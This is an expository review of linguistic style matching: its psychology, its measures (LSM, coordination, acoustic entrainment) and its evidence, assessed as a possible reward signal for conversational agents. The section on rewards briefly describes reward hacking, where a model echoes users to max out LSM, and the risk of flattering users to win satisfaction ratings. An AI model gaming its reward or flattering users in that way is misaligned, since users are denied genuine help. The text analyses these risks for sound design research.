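# Linguistic style matching and entrainment as reward signals for conversational agents

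## Linguistic matching, its measures and its use as a reward

Linguistic matching is the tendency of people in conversation to become more like each other in their words, grammar, pitch and pace. For example, a shopkeeper who has been talking fast might slow down when answering a customer who speaks slowly. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an experiment on matching words by the psychologists Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter. Shopkeepers were significantly more likely to include "at" in their answer, as in "At five o'clock", when the question was "At what time does your shop close?" rather than "What time does your shop close?"

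Researchers in several fields study linguistic matching under different names. Social psychologists call it accommodation, a term that also covers moving away from a partner's way of speaking. Speech scientists call it entrainment, and psychologists who count small grammatical words call it linguistic style matching, or LSM. Matching tends to correlate with liking, trust and success at shared tasks, so some engineers have built conversational agents that match their users' language, and a few have trained agents with a matching score as the reward. Whether such a score measures anything people value in a conversation depends on why people match and on what the score counts.

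### Why people match

The social psychologist Howard Giles and his collaborators began developing communication accommodation theory in the 1970s, at first to explain shifts of accent and switches between languages. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, distinguish convergence, in which a speaker shifts towards the partner's way of communicating; divergence, in which the speaker shifts to accentuate the difference; and maintenance, in which the speaker carries on as before, whatever the partner does. Convergence can be partial. In an example from Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, a person who talks at 50 words a minute may speed up to match a partner's 100, or only to 75. Speakers can also converge on some features while diverging on others. In one study that they cite, women talking with men converged on the number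 of words and interruptions but diverged in how much they laughed.

Giles and Ogay give two main motives for convergence. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants approval has reason to sound like the listener. A shared style also makes each side easier to understand and predict. But convergence can also hurt a speaker's standing with others. A student who picks up a professor's manner of speech may impress the professor but seem disloyal to the other students. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, propose that people are more likely to converge when they want the listener's approval and expect to gain more than they lose.

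Divergence usually marks membership of a group. In an experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, Welsh people learning Welsh answered survey questions in a language laboratory. The questioner, who sounded very English, at one point challenged them to say why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents became broader than in their replies to a neutral question. Some put Welsh words into their answers, and one woman was silent for a while and then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. But divergence is not always hostile. For example, therapists may talk less so that their patients will talk more.

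Listeners judge convergence largely by the motive they attribute to it. They generally rate speakers who converge as more cooperative than those who diverge or keep their own style, but Giles and Ogay report that listeners also consider the speaker's competence in the language, the effort involved and any outside pressure. After the Pacific War, Emperor Hirohito travelled around Japan speaking in a gentle, everyday style instead of formal court language, and the public approved overwhelmingly. A professor who adopts students' slang also converges downward, but the students may find it condescending. In Spain, a norm once reserved Catalan for conversation between Catalans, so when Castilian speakers tried to use it, Catalans often answered in Castilian. This counts as convergence because the Catalans switched to their partners' language, but the Castilian speakers felt rebuffed.

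The amount of accommodation matters too. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents whatever their abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while some with much lower abilities found it nurturing. *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) cites earlier findings that near-complete matching can seem cloying or derisive, and that strong matching on many features at once can sound like mockery. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) gives the current form of the principle, which is that accommodation brings rapport and understanding when speakers calibrate it well, and the reverse when they calibrate it badly. Good calibration depends on the setting and on what the listener expects. A similarity score doesn't account for the setting, the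 listener's abilities and expectations, or the speaker's motive.

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod (2004) explain matching through priming rather than a social motive. Hearing a word or a construction activates it in the hearer's mind, which makes the hearer more likely to use it next. They argue that this happens automatically and with almost no mental effort, because people use the same representations to understand speech and to produce it. One of their main examples is a cooperative maze game in which two players in separate rooms each look at a copy of the maze and have to tell each other where they are. One player began with "two along from the bottom one up", and after some confusion the pair settled on counting along paths from a corner. Other pairs described the maze as a set of shapes, such as an "upside down T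 shape". Both members of a pair came to use the same scheme, and they seldom discussed which one to use.

People match each other's grammar in a similar way. In an experiment by Holly Branigan and colleagues, people took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly reading from a script. After the partner said "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", they tended to use the same order in their own descriptions. After "the cowboy offering the robber the banana", they tended to use that order instead. The effect was considerably stronger when the new description used the same verb as the partner's. Pickering and Garrod conclude that matching spreads between levels, so that shared words encourage shared grammar and both encourage a shared picture of the situation. They do not extend this to opinions. Two people arguing about the Conservative and Labour parties have to mean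 the same parties by those names, but they can still disagree about which is better.

*Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), a commentary published with the article, argues that automatic processes leave much of dialogue unexplained and proposes additional processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. Film scripts are relevant to this dispute because a screenwriter writes both sides of a conversation and so doesn't gain the approval that one character might win from another by matching. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee collected 220,579 exchanges from 617 films and found immediate matching in all nine classes of small grammatical words they examined. They take this as evidence that matching has become part of people's idea of how conversation sounds, and so appears even when the writer has nothing to gain socially. Twitter users matched each other more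 than film characters did in every class, so a social motive may also contribute, although tweets and scripts differ in many other ways.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied a narrower kind of matching, in which partners use the same names for things. In one of their experiments, speakers in separate conversations had only about a 10% chance of using the same term for the same common object. Within one conversation, however, partners soon settle on a single term. As Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) summarise it, Brennan and Clark's explanation is that partners who agree on a name form a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. Later research has mostly asked what problems breaking such a pact causes, and to what extent the pact is specific to the partner who made it. Pickering and Garrod themselves note that speakers modify these expressions when the partner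 changes. We would not expect this from priming alone, because a recently heard word should stay active regardless of who is listening.

These explanations have different consequences for agent design. If matching signals regard, its value depends partly on what the listener believes about the speaker. If matching helps two people refer to the same things, an agent benefits from adopting the user's terms regardless of what the user believes about it. If matching is mostly a by-product of priming, an agent could reproduce the surface pattern without whatever made the human conversation go well.

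### The measures

Most scores for text count function words: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and other short words that carry style more than topic. Speakers rarely keep track of them, and two people can use them at similar rates while talking about entirely different subjects. LSM, which the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed, compares the two speakers' rates. A program counts what percentage of each speaker's words falls into each of nine classes (personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers). For each class, with a and b as the two percentages,

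LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

and the overall score is the mean of the nine results. If articles make up 8% of one speaker's words and 6% of the other's, the difference is 2 and the sum is 14, so the class scores 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Identical rates give 1. If one speaker uses a class and the other never does, the score is 0. When neither uses it, the formula would divide zero by zero, so researchers add 0.0001 to the denominator. The fraction is then zero and the class scores 1, a perfect match between two people who both said nothing of the kind.

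LSM ignores the order of messages. Doyle and colleagues imagine a replier who uses a certain class of word only when the partner's previous message did not contain it. If the partner uses that class in about half of all messages, the replier does too, and the pair's LSM score is close to 1.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee use a measure that follows the turns. They take the probability that a reply contains a marker, such as an article, given that the message before it did, and subtract the probability that any reply to that partner contains one:

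coordination = P(marker in reply | marker in prompt) − P(marker in reply)

Suppose that B sends 100 replies to A, and 44 of them contain an article. Fifty of the replies answer messages that contain an article, and 27 of those fifty contain one too. B's coordination towards A is the rate in those fifty replies minus the rate in all 100, or 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10. If B instead ignored A's use of articles, so that 22 of those fifty replies and 22 of the other fifty contained one, coordination would be zero. An LSM score calculated from the overall rates, 50% for A and 44% for B, is 0.94 in both cases.

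The measure is negative when B avoids what A has just used, and its value for B towards A can differ from its value for A towards B. Another reason Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee prefer it to an ordinary correlation is that a correlation would count it against B when B uses a feature missing from A's message. For example, if A asks "What?", which contains no article, B can use one in the answer without failing to accommodate A.

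Voice needs other measures, because pitch, loudness and speaking rate are continuous quantities. Levitan (2020), in *Developing an Integrated Model of Speech Entrainment*, lists three kinds, which researchers apply to a whole conversation or to neighbouring turns:

- Proximity (Levitan's term is similarity) is how close the two speakers' values are. Speakers at 150 and 155 words a minute are closer than speakers at 120 and 180.
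- Convergence over time is a shrinking of the gap, for instance from 40 words a minute in the first half of a conversation to 15 in the second. Accommodation theorists use "convergence" more loosely, for any shift towards the partner.
- Synchrony is rising and falling together. A deep-voiced man and a high-voiced woman may raise and lower their pitch at the same moments and stay equally far apart throughout, which gives high synchrony with low proximity and no convergence.

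Andreas Weise and Rivka Levitan looked for a single underlying tendency to match across eighteen measures, fifteen of voice and three of word choice, and found no correlation between matching on one speech feature and matching on another. They also found no meaningful clusters of conversations with similar profiles. Levitan concludes that there is no such thing as a "high-entrainment" conversation. Training an agent to match pitch alone therefore gives no reason to expect human-like matching in its speaking rate or vocabulary, and an average over many features may hide important differences between them.

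### Chance, length and base rates

Any two speakers of English use articles and prepositions at roughly similar rates, so two people who have never met can have a high LSM score. Researchers therefore need a random-partner control. They pair each speaker with someone from a different conversation, compute the same score, and count as matching only the amount by which the real partners' score is higher. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) applies this control to single replies by replacing the actual reply with an utterance from a random point in a random conversation in the same collection. It also scores the real person's reply, which gives a human baseline for judging a language model's reply.

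Even between human speakers, matching can be only slightly above chance. In radio interviews, Blevins and colleagues found that real replies were significantly closer to the preceding turn than random replies were in eight of the nine function-word classes. In a sample of 1,000 conversations from the film scripts collected by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, the difference was significant only for auxiliary verbs. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had earlier found matching in all nine classes, using a measure sensitive to the order of turns and far more exchanges. Whether two speakers, or a model and its user, are found to match thus depends heavily on the measure and the amount of text.

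Comparison with a random partner controls for what all speakers in a collection have in common, but not for what two particular partners shared before they met, such as a region, profession or education. Doyle and colleagues call this prior likeness homophily, and consider separating it from real accommodation perhaps the most important requirement for any measure. The coordination measure does this by comparing speakers with their own usual rate. A shared topic could also produce matching, since two people discussing directions will both use many prepositions. To check for this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee skipped a turn and compared a reply with something the partner had said earlier in the same conversation. The topic was probably still the same, but matching fell in every word class, sometimes sharply, so topic cannot explain all of the immediate effect.

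Doyle and colleagues showed with simulated conversations that LSM can fall while actual matching rises. They generated 500 pairs of speakers, each exchanging about five pairs of messages of 1 to 25 words, and fixed in advance how strongly the repliers responded to their partners' words. LSM was highest when the repliers did not respond at all. All the speakers had the same baseline rates of word use, so a replier who reacted to the partner, in either direction, moved away from the partner's overall rate. The effect will be weaker among real speakers, whose baseline rates differ.

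Short messages make matching scores noisy. If a user writes eight words without a negation, a reply without one scores 1 for that class, and a reply with a single "not" scores 0. With nine classes in the average, that one word lowers the average by about 0.11. One common score based on repeated words divides their number by the product of the two messages' lengths, so its maximum falls from 0.2 after a five-word message to 0.05 after a twenty-word message.

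Base rates also distort the scores. A difference of one percentage point lowers LSM slightly for a common word class and much more for a rare one. Rates of 15% and 14% give an LSM of 0.97, while rates of 2% and 1% give 0.67. The maximum coordination score falls as a speaker's base rate rises, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the Twitter messages that Doyle and colleagues studied, 58% contained a preposition and 14% contained a word such as "we" or "us". A speaker with those rates could score at most 0.42 on prepositions and 0.86 on "we" words, even by using them in every reply to a message that contained them.

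Doyle and colleagues instead measure the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit. Their statistical model also assumes that different pairs of people behave similarly unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which makes the estimates more stable for people who exchange only two or three messages. Using this model on Twitter data, they found an effect of a user's power on how much others match them, which the subtraction method had missed.

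### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. The model produces a reply, and a program or a person gives the reply a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards whatever earns the highest reward, because the algorithm has no other information about what the developers wanted.

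Developers usually want a conversational agent to provide something like a helpful or comfortable conversation, which nobody can compute directly, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Matching is a tempting proxy because a program can score it instantly without asking the user anything. Any proxy risks reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without achieving the real aim. The simplest way to hack LSM is to repeat the user's message word for word, which produces identical rates in every word class and a perfect score of 1.

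The coordination measure is harder to exploit in some respects. An agent that puts an article in every reply gains nothing, because its ordinary rate is then 100% and the subtraction leaves zero. But a probability cannot be estimated from one reply, so a developer using this measure as a reward would have to compute it over a long conversation or a large batch. The model would then get little information about which replies had helped. LSM can score each reply on its own, though scores for short messages are noisy.

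Matching can enter the reward in three ways. The simplest is to give a higher reward for a higher matching score. Research on people gives little support for this design. Levitan notes that no study has suggested that people match their partners' speech exactly, and accommodation researchers have documented that people can react badly to excessive matching. Training a model this way encourages over-convergence, meaning closer matching than a real person showed at the same point in the same conversation.

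Another design rewards a target amount of matching, for example by subtracting from the reward the distance between the agent's score and the human baseline. If people in a given setting score 0.70 on average, and three candidate replies score 0.50, 0.72 and 0.95, the first design would favour the reply at 0.95. With a target of 0.70, the penalties are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.25, so the reply at 0.72 ranks first and the near-echo at 0.95 ranks last. Researchers in Nara, Japan, gave a chatbot a reward of this type. Rewarding a target amount fits the idea of calibrated accommodation better, provided that the target is right, but the right target may differ between a joke and a complaint, or between users. A reply can also hit the target exactly and still be useless, because function-word rates don't measure whether an answer is true or relevant.

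The last design rewards an outcome, such as user satisfaction or task completion, instead of matching itself. The agent then learns to match only where matching, or something that accompanies it, raises the score, so designers don't have to decide how much matching is good. But satisfaction is a proxy, and users may rate a reply highly because it flatters them or agrees with them. If an agent trained on such ratings comes to sound more like its users, it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether users were rewarding the tone, the agreement or the help.

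## Speed dates, couples and cooperative games: what matching predicts between people

The case for rewarding a matching score rests on studies of conversations between people. The study that chatbot designers cite most, *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues, 2011), tested whether LSM could predict which speed daters would want to meet again and which couples would stay together.

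### Speed dates and instant messages

The first sample came from speed-dating events at Northwestern University, where 187 heterosexual volunteers each had four-minute dates with up to twelve people. The researchers transcribed 40 dates, which they chose to vary widely in quality. No pair had met before, and nobody appeared in more than one of these dates. Within 24 hours, each person reported on a website whether they wanted to see each partner again.

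The researchers calculated a single LSM score for each date from everything the two people said. Such a score can't distinguish adaptation during the date from similarity that existed before it.

When LSM was one standard deviation higher, the odds that both people wanted to meet again were 3.05 times as high. The probability rises by a smaller factor, for example from 20% to about 43%. Among pairs with LSM above the median, 33.3% were mutually interested, against 9.1% of the rest. With 40 dates, those percentages must mean six pairs out of 18 and two out of 22, so the finding is based on eight mutually interested pairs.

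The estimate is therefore very imprecise. The published coefficient and standard error give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.05 to 8.7, so the relationship could be almost absent or very strong. Choosing dates of widely varying quality may also have made the association look stronger than it would be among ordinary dates.

The researchers print excerpts from two conversations. In one, which scored 0.77, a woman from an Iowa town of 700 people talks with a man from New Jersey, who insists that his part of the state has a lot in common with Iowa. Both wanted to meet again. In the other, which scored 0.54, a man asks a woman from Texas whether she is a fan of the university football team. She answers that "fan would be the wrong word", he suggests that it might be an understatement, and she has to correct him. At least one of them did not want to meet again. We can guess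 which date went better from the content alone, and the low LSM score may have been a by-product of the misunderstanding.

The second sample was 86 young couples who messaged each other daily and had been together for an average of about 1.3 years. Each couple provided ten days of instant messages, about 1,000 words per person in each of three periods. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with LSM above the median were still dating, compared with 53.5% of the others (33 and 23 couples, if the groups were equal in size). The odds ratio was 1.95 per standard deviation of LSM (confidence interval about 1.15 to 3.3). This effect is smaller than the one in the speed dates, but the estimate is more precise.

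LSM had almost no relationship with what people reported about their partners. It correlated at 0.06 with the speed daters' sense of having a lot in common and at 0.11 with the couples' satisfaction, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Perceived similarity and satisfaction also predicted the outcomes, but LSM predicted them independently of these reports. Ireland and colleagues see this as a strength, since LSM adds information that a questionnaire misses. But it is a problem for a designer who wants a substitute for user satisfaction, because the couples who matched most were hardly more satisfied than the rest.

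Later evidence on dating is mixed. Ireland's dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, compares three reasons why similar speakers might like each other. They may converge during the conversation, they may have had similar styles beforehand, or one of them may have a typical style, which most people find easy to process. In four-minute face-to-face conversations, men and women were more interested in contacting partners with whom their style had converged. Men were also more interested in women whose usual style already resembled their own. In eight-minute online chats, which are closer to a conversation with a chatbot, convergence predicted interest for men but not for women.

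A larger set of speed dates does not support the original 2011 finding. Across 174 transcripts of four-minute heterosexual dates, language style was not related to interest in dating the partner, possibly because people adapt their style whether or not they are interested. *Language, agency, and deliberation*, a 2026 paper on citizen participation, still treats the 2011 finding as settled, describing LSM's predictive value as "demonstrated" in speed dating and in established relationships.

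### Engagement and rapport

Nine years before the speed-dating paper, *Linguistic style matching in social interaction* (2002), by Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker, found that the degree of LSM was unrelated to the quality of the interaction, whether the participants or outside judges rated it. The paper reports two experiments in which students, 130 in the first and 32 in the second, talked in pairs in private internet chat rooms. It also analyses the official transcripts of the Watergate tapes, in which President Nixon talks with his aides Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Dean. People did match each other's style, both over whole conversations and from turn to turn.

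Niederhoffer and Pennebaker conclude that matching reflects engagement more than rapport. People match when they are attending closely to each other, which they may do in a quarrel as well as in a friendly talk. On this account, a couple arguing about money could score higher than two colleagues making small talk. An agent rewarded for LSM would then learn to imitate the language of attentive people, whether or not its users enjoyed the conversation.

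The 2002 and 2011 results are not perfectly comparable, because the two papers use different metrics, both among the three that Müller-Frommeyer (2019) counts under the name LSM. Still, the near-zero correlation between couples' LSM and their satisfaction fits the engagement account well. Ireland and colleagues speculate that people coordinate with a partner to the degree that they find the partner engaging.

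If LSM predicts mutual interest because it reveals that both people are engaged, then a high score has to come from both sides. Ireland and colleagues make this point when they describe matching as requiring "some degree of complicity" from each partner. An agent trained to match would do all of the adapting itself. Its LSM score would be high whether the user was fascinated or bored, so the score would no longer show whether both sides were engaged.

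Other signs of interest may matter more than function words. Scientific American reported that in a study of nearly 1,000 speed dates, women felt a connection with men whose replies showed interest in the women's remarks. For example, when one woman mentioned playing in an orchestra, the man answered, "Oh that's cool." Daters also felt a connection when one interrupted the other to show enthusiasm.

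### Frequent words in cooperative games

Studies of shared tasks have an advantage over studies of dating because researchers can measure success without asking for anyone's opinion. Much of this work uses the Columbia Games Corpus, about nine hours of recorded conversation between pairs of people playing computer games. Thirteen people took part in twelve sessions, and eleven of them returned for a second session with a new partner. The partners sat on either side of a curtain, each with a laptop, and could communicate only by talking. In one game, one player described where an object was on the screen, and the other tried to put it in the same place. The pair earned up to 100 points depending on how close it was.

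Nenkova, Gravano and Hirschberg (2008), in *High Frequency Word Entrainment in Spoken Dialogue*, measured how closely two speakers matched in their use of very common words. For each word, they calculated its share of each speaker's words and took the negative of the absolute difference, so that zero is a perfect match. They then summed these values over a set of words. In 48 dialogues, the sum for the 25 most frequent words in the game had a correlation of 0.376 with the players' score, so matching accounted for 14% of the variation in scores. For the 25 most frequent words in the whole corpus, the correlation was 0.341, or 12% of the variation.

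The result depended on the formula. Nenkova and colleagues also tried one that compares the raw counts for each word and divides the total difference by the total number of uses. With this formula the two correlations fell to 0.260 and 0.187, neither statistically significant. For words of agreement such as "okay" and "yeah", the correlation rose from 0.230 under the first formula to a significant 0.372 under the second. For "uh" and "um" it was about zero under both. The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because the significance tests treat the 48 dialogues as independent although the same few pairs produced all of them.

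*Looking for structure in lexical and acoustic-prosodic entrainment behaviors* (Weise and Levitan, 2018) later found that, on the frequent-word measure, speakers in the object-placing games were not significantly more similar to their partners than to people they had never met. In Switchboard, a much larger collection of telephone conversations, partners were significantly more similar than strangers, and Weise and Levitan attribute the difference between the two collections to Switchboard's size. But the frequent words in the Columbia corpus include "left", "right", "top" and "bottom". Two players who both talk about positions will score as matched on these words, so the correlation with success may partly show that good pairs shared the work of describing.

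Nenkova and colleagues used Switchboard to test whether matching predicts how natural a conversation seems. Annotators had rated each conversation from 1 (very natural) to 5. The researchers took 250 conversations rated 1 and 250 rated 3 or worse, and used the speakers' matching on 25 common words to predict which group each belonged to. The model was right 63.76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test left out conversations rated 2, which would probably have been the hardest to classify. Matching therefore gives some information about how natural a conversation sounds, but a reward that misjudged more than a third of clear cases would be very noisy.

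Nenkova and colleagues also examined turn-taking in twelve dialogues. Speakers who matched more on frequent words interrupted each other less (a correlation of −0.612), and those who matched more on words of agreement left shorter silences between turns (−0.757). They suggest that a dialogue system might reduce interruptions by matching its users, but caution that their study shows association, not causation. Twelve dialogues is also a very small sample for so many correlations.

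### Voice and outsiders' judgments

In *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment and Social Behavior*, Levitan, Gravano and colleagues (2012) used the same object-placing games to study voice. They compared partners on eight features, including mean and maximum loudness, pitch, speaking rate, and several measures of roughness and hoarseness. To measure social behavior, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to listen to each of 168 short tasks and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a speaker was encouraging the partner. Five people judged each task, so every speaker had a score from 0 to 5 on each question.

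People listening to recordings judged speakers to be more encouraging when the speakers' loudness was close to their partner's. The correlation for mean loudness was 0.36 in mixed-gender pairs and 0.39 in male pairs. In female pairs, mean loudness showed no significant correlation, but maximum loudness did, at 0.24. These judgments don't show whether the partner felt encouraged.

Closer matching sometimes went with a worse impression. In mixed pairs, speakers who were closer in pitch seemed to be trying harder to be liked, and the listeners were less likely to prefer speakers who gave that impression. Closer matching on jitter, a small irregularity in pitch that makes a voice sound rough, went with more awkward conversations in both mixed pairs and pairs of women, and with less encouragement in mixed pairs. A reward that added up similarity on all eight features would still count jitter matching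 in the agent's favour.

The pattern also varied between groups. In pairs of men, closer matching on maximum pitch was strongly correlated with shorter silences between turns (|r| = 0.61). In mixed pairs, none of the eight features had a significant relationship with silences. Only seven men took part, so the difference may come from a few individuals rather than from sex. Levitan and colleagues examined four social judgments, eight voice features and three kinds of pair, which makes 96 combinations. Sixteen were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about five. Some of the associations are probably real, but we can't be confident about any particular weak one.

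A designer also can't choose one measure to stand for the others. Weise and Levitan found that different kinds of matching hardly correlate, both in the Columbia games and in 2,433 Switchboard conversations. In Switchboard, the only correlations above 0.1 were between measures of the same vocal feature (pitch, loudness or rate) or between their three measures of word choice. When they tried to compress their 18 measures into a few underlying dimensions, they needed 15 dimensions to keep 95% of the variation.

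### Grammar and finding the way

The best evidence linking matching to success comes from the HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 conversations in which one person describes a route and another draws it. Their maps of the same imaginary landscape differ slightly, and neither can be sure what is on the other's. The area between the intended and drawn routes measures their error. In *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, Reitter and Moore (2007) counted how often the speakers reused words and grammatical constructions, and used these counts to train a statistical model to predict this area.

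For complete conversations, the model explained 17% of the variation in success. Length alone explained 9%, so repetition added about eight percentage points. Given only the first five minutes, the model still explained 14%, but this fell to 6% without information on grammar and 7% without information on words.

Reitter and Moore then separated short-term priming from long-term adaptation. They measured priming by how quickly the chance of repeating a construction fell over the 15 seconds after someone used it. The chance clearly fell, but no faster in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones. For adaptation, they tested whether constructions in the second half of a conversation had already appeared in the first half, using paired halves from unrelated conversations as a control. They left out ten seconds in the middle to exclude short-term priming. Long-term adaptation was stronger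 in pairs who drew the route more accurately.

A reward score that compares each reply with the message just before it measures the short-term effect, which was unrelated to success on the maps. The long-term effect, which was related to success, developed over minutes, so a developer would have to score whole conversations to reward it, as with the coordination measure. Reitter and Moore also count speakers' repetition of their own constructions as well as their partner's, so a pair could score well because each speaker is individually consistent.

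Their study answers the common objection that success makes people match. Nobody told the participants whether they were on the right track, and they often passed a landmark on the wrong side without noticing, so doing well is unlikely to have made most pairs adapt more. A third factor, such as how carefully both people were listening, could still explain both the repetition and the accurate route. Adaptation went up again among some of the least successful pairs. They may have noticed that something was wrong and changed strategy, or, as Reitter and Moore put it, "too much alignment (and too little risk-taking) is unhelpful".

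### When moving apart goes with engagement

These studies all measure similarity, but a good listener may become quieter as the other person becomes more excited. *Disentrainment may be a Positive Thing* (Pérez, Gálvez and Gravano, 2016) tested whether such opposite movements could also be a good sign. It defined two scores for how far speakers' voices vary together over a conversation. Both scores rise when the voices move in the same direction, but when they move in opposite directions, one falls and the other rises. Only the score that rises in both cases correlated significantly with positive judgments of the conversation, such as how engaged the speakers seemed.

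*Métricas de mimetización acústico-prosódica en hablantes y su relación con rasgos sociales de diálogos* (Pérez, 2016), a thesis in Spanish, describes how the scores work. For pitch, Pérez averaged each speaker's values over 16-second windows starting every 8 seconds. Pérez then shifted one speaker's series of averages in time against the other's and kept the correlation with the largest absolute value. A correlation near 1 means that one speaker's pitch followed the other's, and one near −1 means that it moved in the opposite direction. The first score is this correlation. The second is its absolute value, so −0.8 counts the same as 0.8.

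Pérez compared the first score with listeners' judgments of the object-placing games from the Columbia corpus, using 210 observations, each of one speaker in one task. Of the 72 comparisons between nine voice features and eight judgments, three were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Two of these went against expectation, since speakers whose maximum pitch followed their partner's seemed less clear and more bored. Levitan and colleagues had found many more associations in the same games with a simpler measure of how close the speakers' average values were, so whether matching appears to matter can depend on the measure used.

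The positive result for the second score calls for caution for two reasons. First, Pérez introduced this score after the first had produced almost nothing, and tested it on the same conversations. Second, many tasks were short, and the method accepts a correlation from as few as four pairs of windows. With so few points, large correlations in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the second score may partly measure how short the task was. Even so, the study gives developers a reason not to assume that moving apart is a failure. A reward for similarity would penalise an agent for staying calm while its user became louder.

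Diverging in style may not be harmful in written language either. In *Language style (mis)matching*, Markowitz (2025) found that people had more positive attitudes to entertainment media when the creator's style was unlike their own. This doesn't directly contradict the dating studies, because reading or watching is not a conversation, and people may want different things from entertainment than from a partner.

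### Liking, topic and power as causes of matching

A correlation between matching and success is only useful for training if matching contributes to the success. There is good evidence that liking someone leads people to match them. People copy the facial expressions of friends more than those of strangers, and they copy likeable strangers more than unlikeable ones. In an experiment by Jessica Lakin and Tanya Chartrand, people told to get on well with someone copied that person's behaviour more. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* reviews this work. *The Modulation of Mimicry by Ethnic Group-Membership and Emotional Expressions* adds that people mimic more when they need to win back a place in a group. If speed daters match because they are already attracted to each other, making an agent match its user will not make the user attracted to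 it.

A conversation's topic can also produce both matching and enjoyment. Reitter and Moore concentrated on grammar partly because the labels printed on the maps would lead both speakers to use the same names even if neither influenced the other. LSM avoids most of this problem by ignoring nouns and verbs, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee showed that topic can't explain all the matching in function words. But two people who find a topic that interests them both will also talk more freely and probably enjoy the conversation more. Their matching might then accompany the enjoyment without causing it.

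Power also affects matching. In *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017) gave people more or less power in instant-messaging conversations. People with less power were more likely to adapt their style. Because the researchers assigned the power, we can be fairly confident that it caused the matching. A high score in an ordinary transcript doesn't necessarily mean that either person enjoyed the conversation. It may reflect deference, as when a job applicant picks up the interviewer's phrasing.

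Power also affects whether matching is associated with success. In one set of negotiation experiments, verbal mimicry accompanied better outcomes when the two sides cooperated with equal power or competed with unequal power. A designer would need to know which of these situations an agent and its user are in. It isn't obvious who has the power, because the user can end the conversation at any time but may also depend on the agent for information.

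Finally, some matching may result from what people notice. Levitan and colleagues found that speakers adjusted more when their partner was unusually loud, quiet, fast or slow. This fits the idea that perceiving a behaviour makes us more likely to produce it, even if neither person likes the other.

### Experiments on being mimicked

Researchers can test whether matching causes liking by having someone mimic one group of people and not another. In the best-known study of this kind, from 1999, Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh had an assistant copy some participants' posture and mannerisms. Those participants liked the assistant more and felt that the interaction went more smoothly. Results from recent experiments are less consistent.

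*Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness and prosocial behavior* (2023) describes an experiment with 180 women, meant to re-examine the earlier experiments. An assistant either mimicked each woman or did the reverse. Women with more empathetic personalities felt closer to the assistant in both conditions, and were more willing to donate money and to help. The paper concludes that a single encounter with a mimic has less influence than the person's own traits.

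*The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*, also from 2023, is more favourable. It describes field experiments in a hotel chain and a grocery chain, and reports that the benefits of mimicry spread from the employee to the whole company, even in negative contexts. This is probably the closest human setting to a company's chatbot, although customers may see mimicry as friendly in an employee but not in software.

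The largest effect comes from *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (2022). Participants rated how much they liked another person on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.92 with mimicry and 3.66 without it. The difference of 1.26 points is about one standard deviation, a large effect for social psychology. The experiment also varied what participants knew about the person's past behaviour. They liked the person much less if that behaviour was immoral, but mimicry raised liking by a similar amount whether it was good or bad. If mimicry by a conversational agent had a similar effect, users would like the agent more even when it had given them reason to dislike it.

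*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (2016) reports two studies with virtual characters and recommends caution about "the dominant view that being imitated by another person always leads to rapport". In the first study, the character copied people's movements after a delay of one or three seconds. The researchers recruited until each group had the same number of people who hadn't noticed the copying, which took 37 people for the one-second group and 26 for the three-second group. Eleven more people therefore noticed the faster copying, so any agent that matches its user immediately risks being noticed.

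These experiments show that mimicry can cause liking, but not that it does so reliably. They also test a different behaviour from LSM. Copying someone's posture or repeating a customer's order is a specific act that the other person could notice. A small change in how often someone uses articles and prepositions is much harder to notice, and Ireland and colleagues cite evidence that even trained observers can't detect it.

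*Does It Matter What I Say?* (2020) cites the only meta-analysis covered here, which found that accommodation consistently goes with positive evaluations of a conversation, while divergence or a failure to accommodate goes with negative ones. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the association than any single experiment. But much accommodation involves judging what the listener needs, so the finding only indirectly supports a similarity score. The same paper points to asking questions as another way to become more likeable, and an experiment that varied the number of questions found that asking more increased liking. An agent might gain more from showing interest in this way than from adjusting its pronouns.

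### How much a designer can conclude

Significant correlations between matching and a good outcome are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, which means matching accounts for roughly 4% to 16% of the variance in outcomes. The true average is probably lower, since many comparisons showed no significant correlation and researchers tend to describe the measures that worked.

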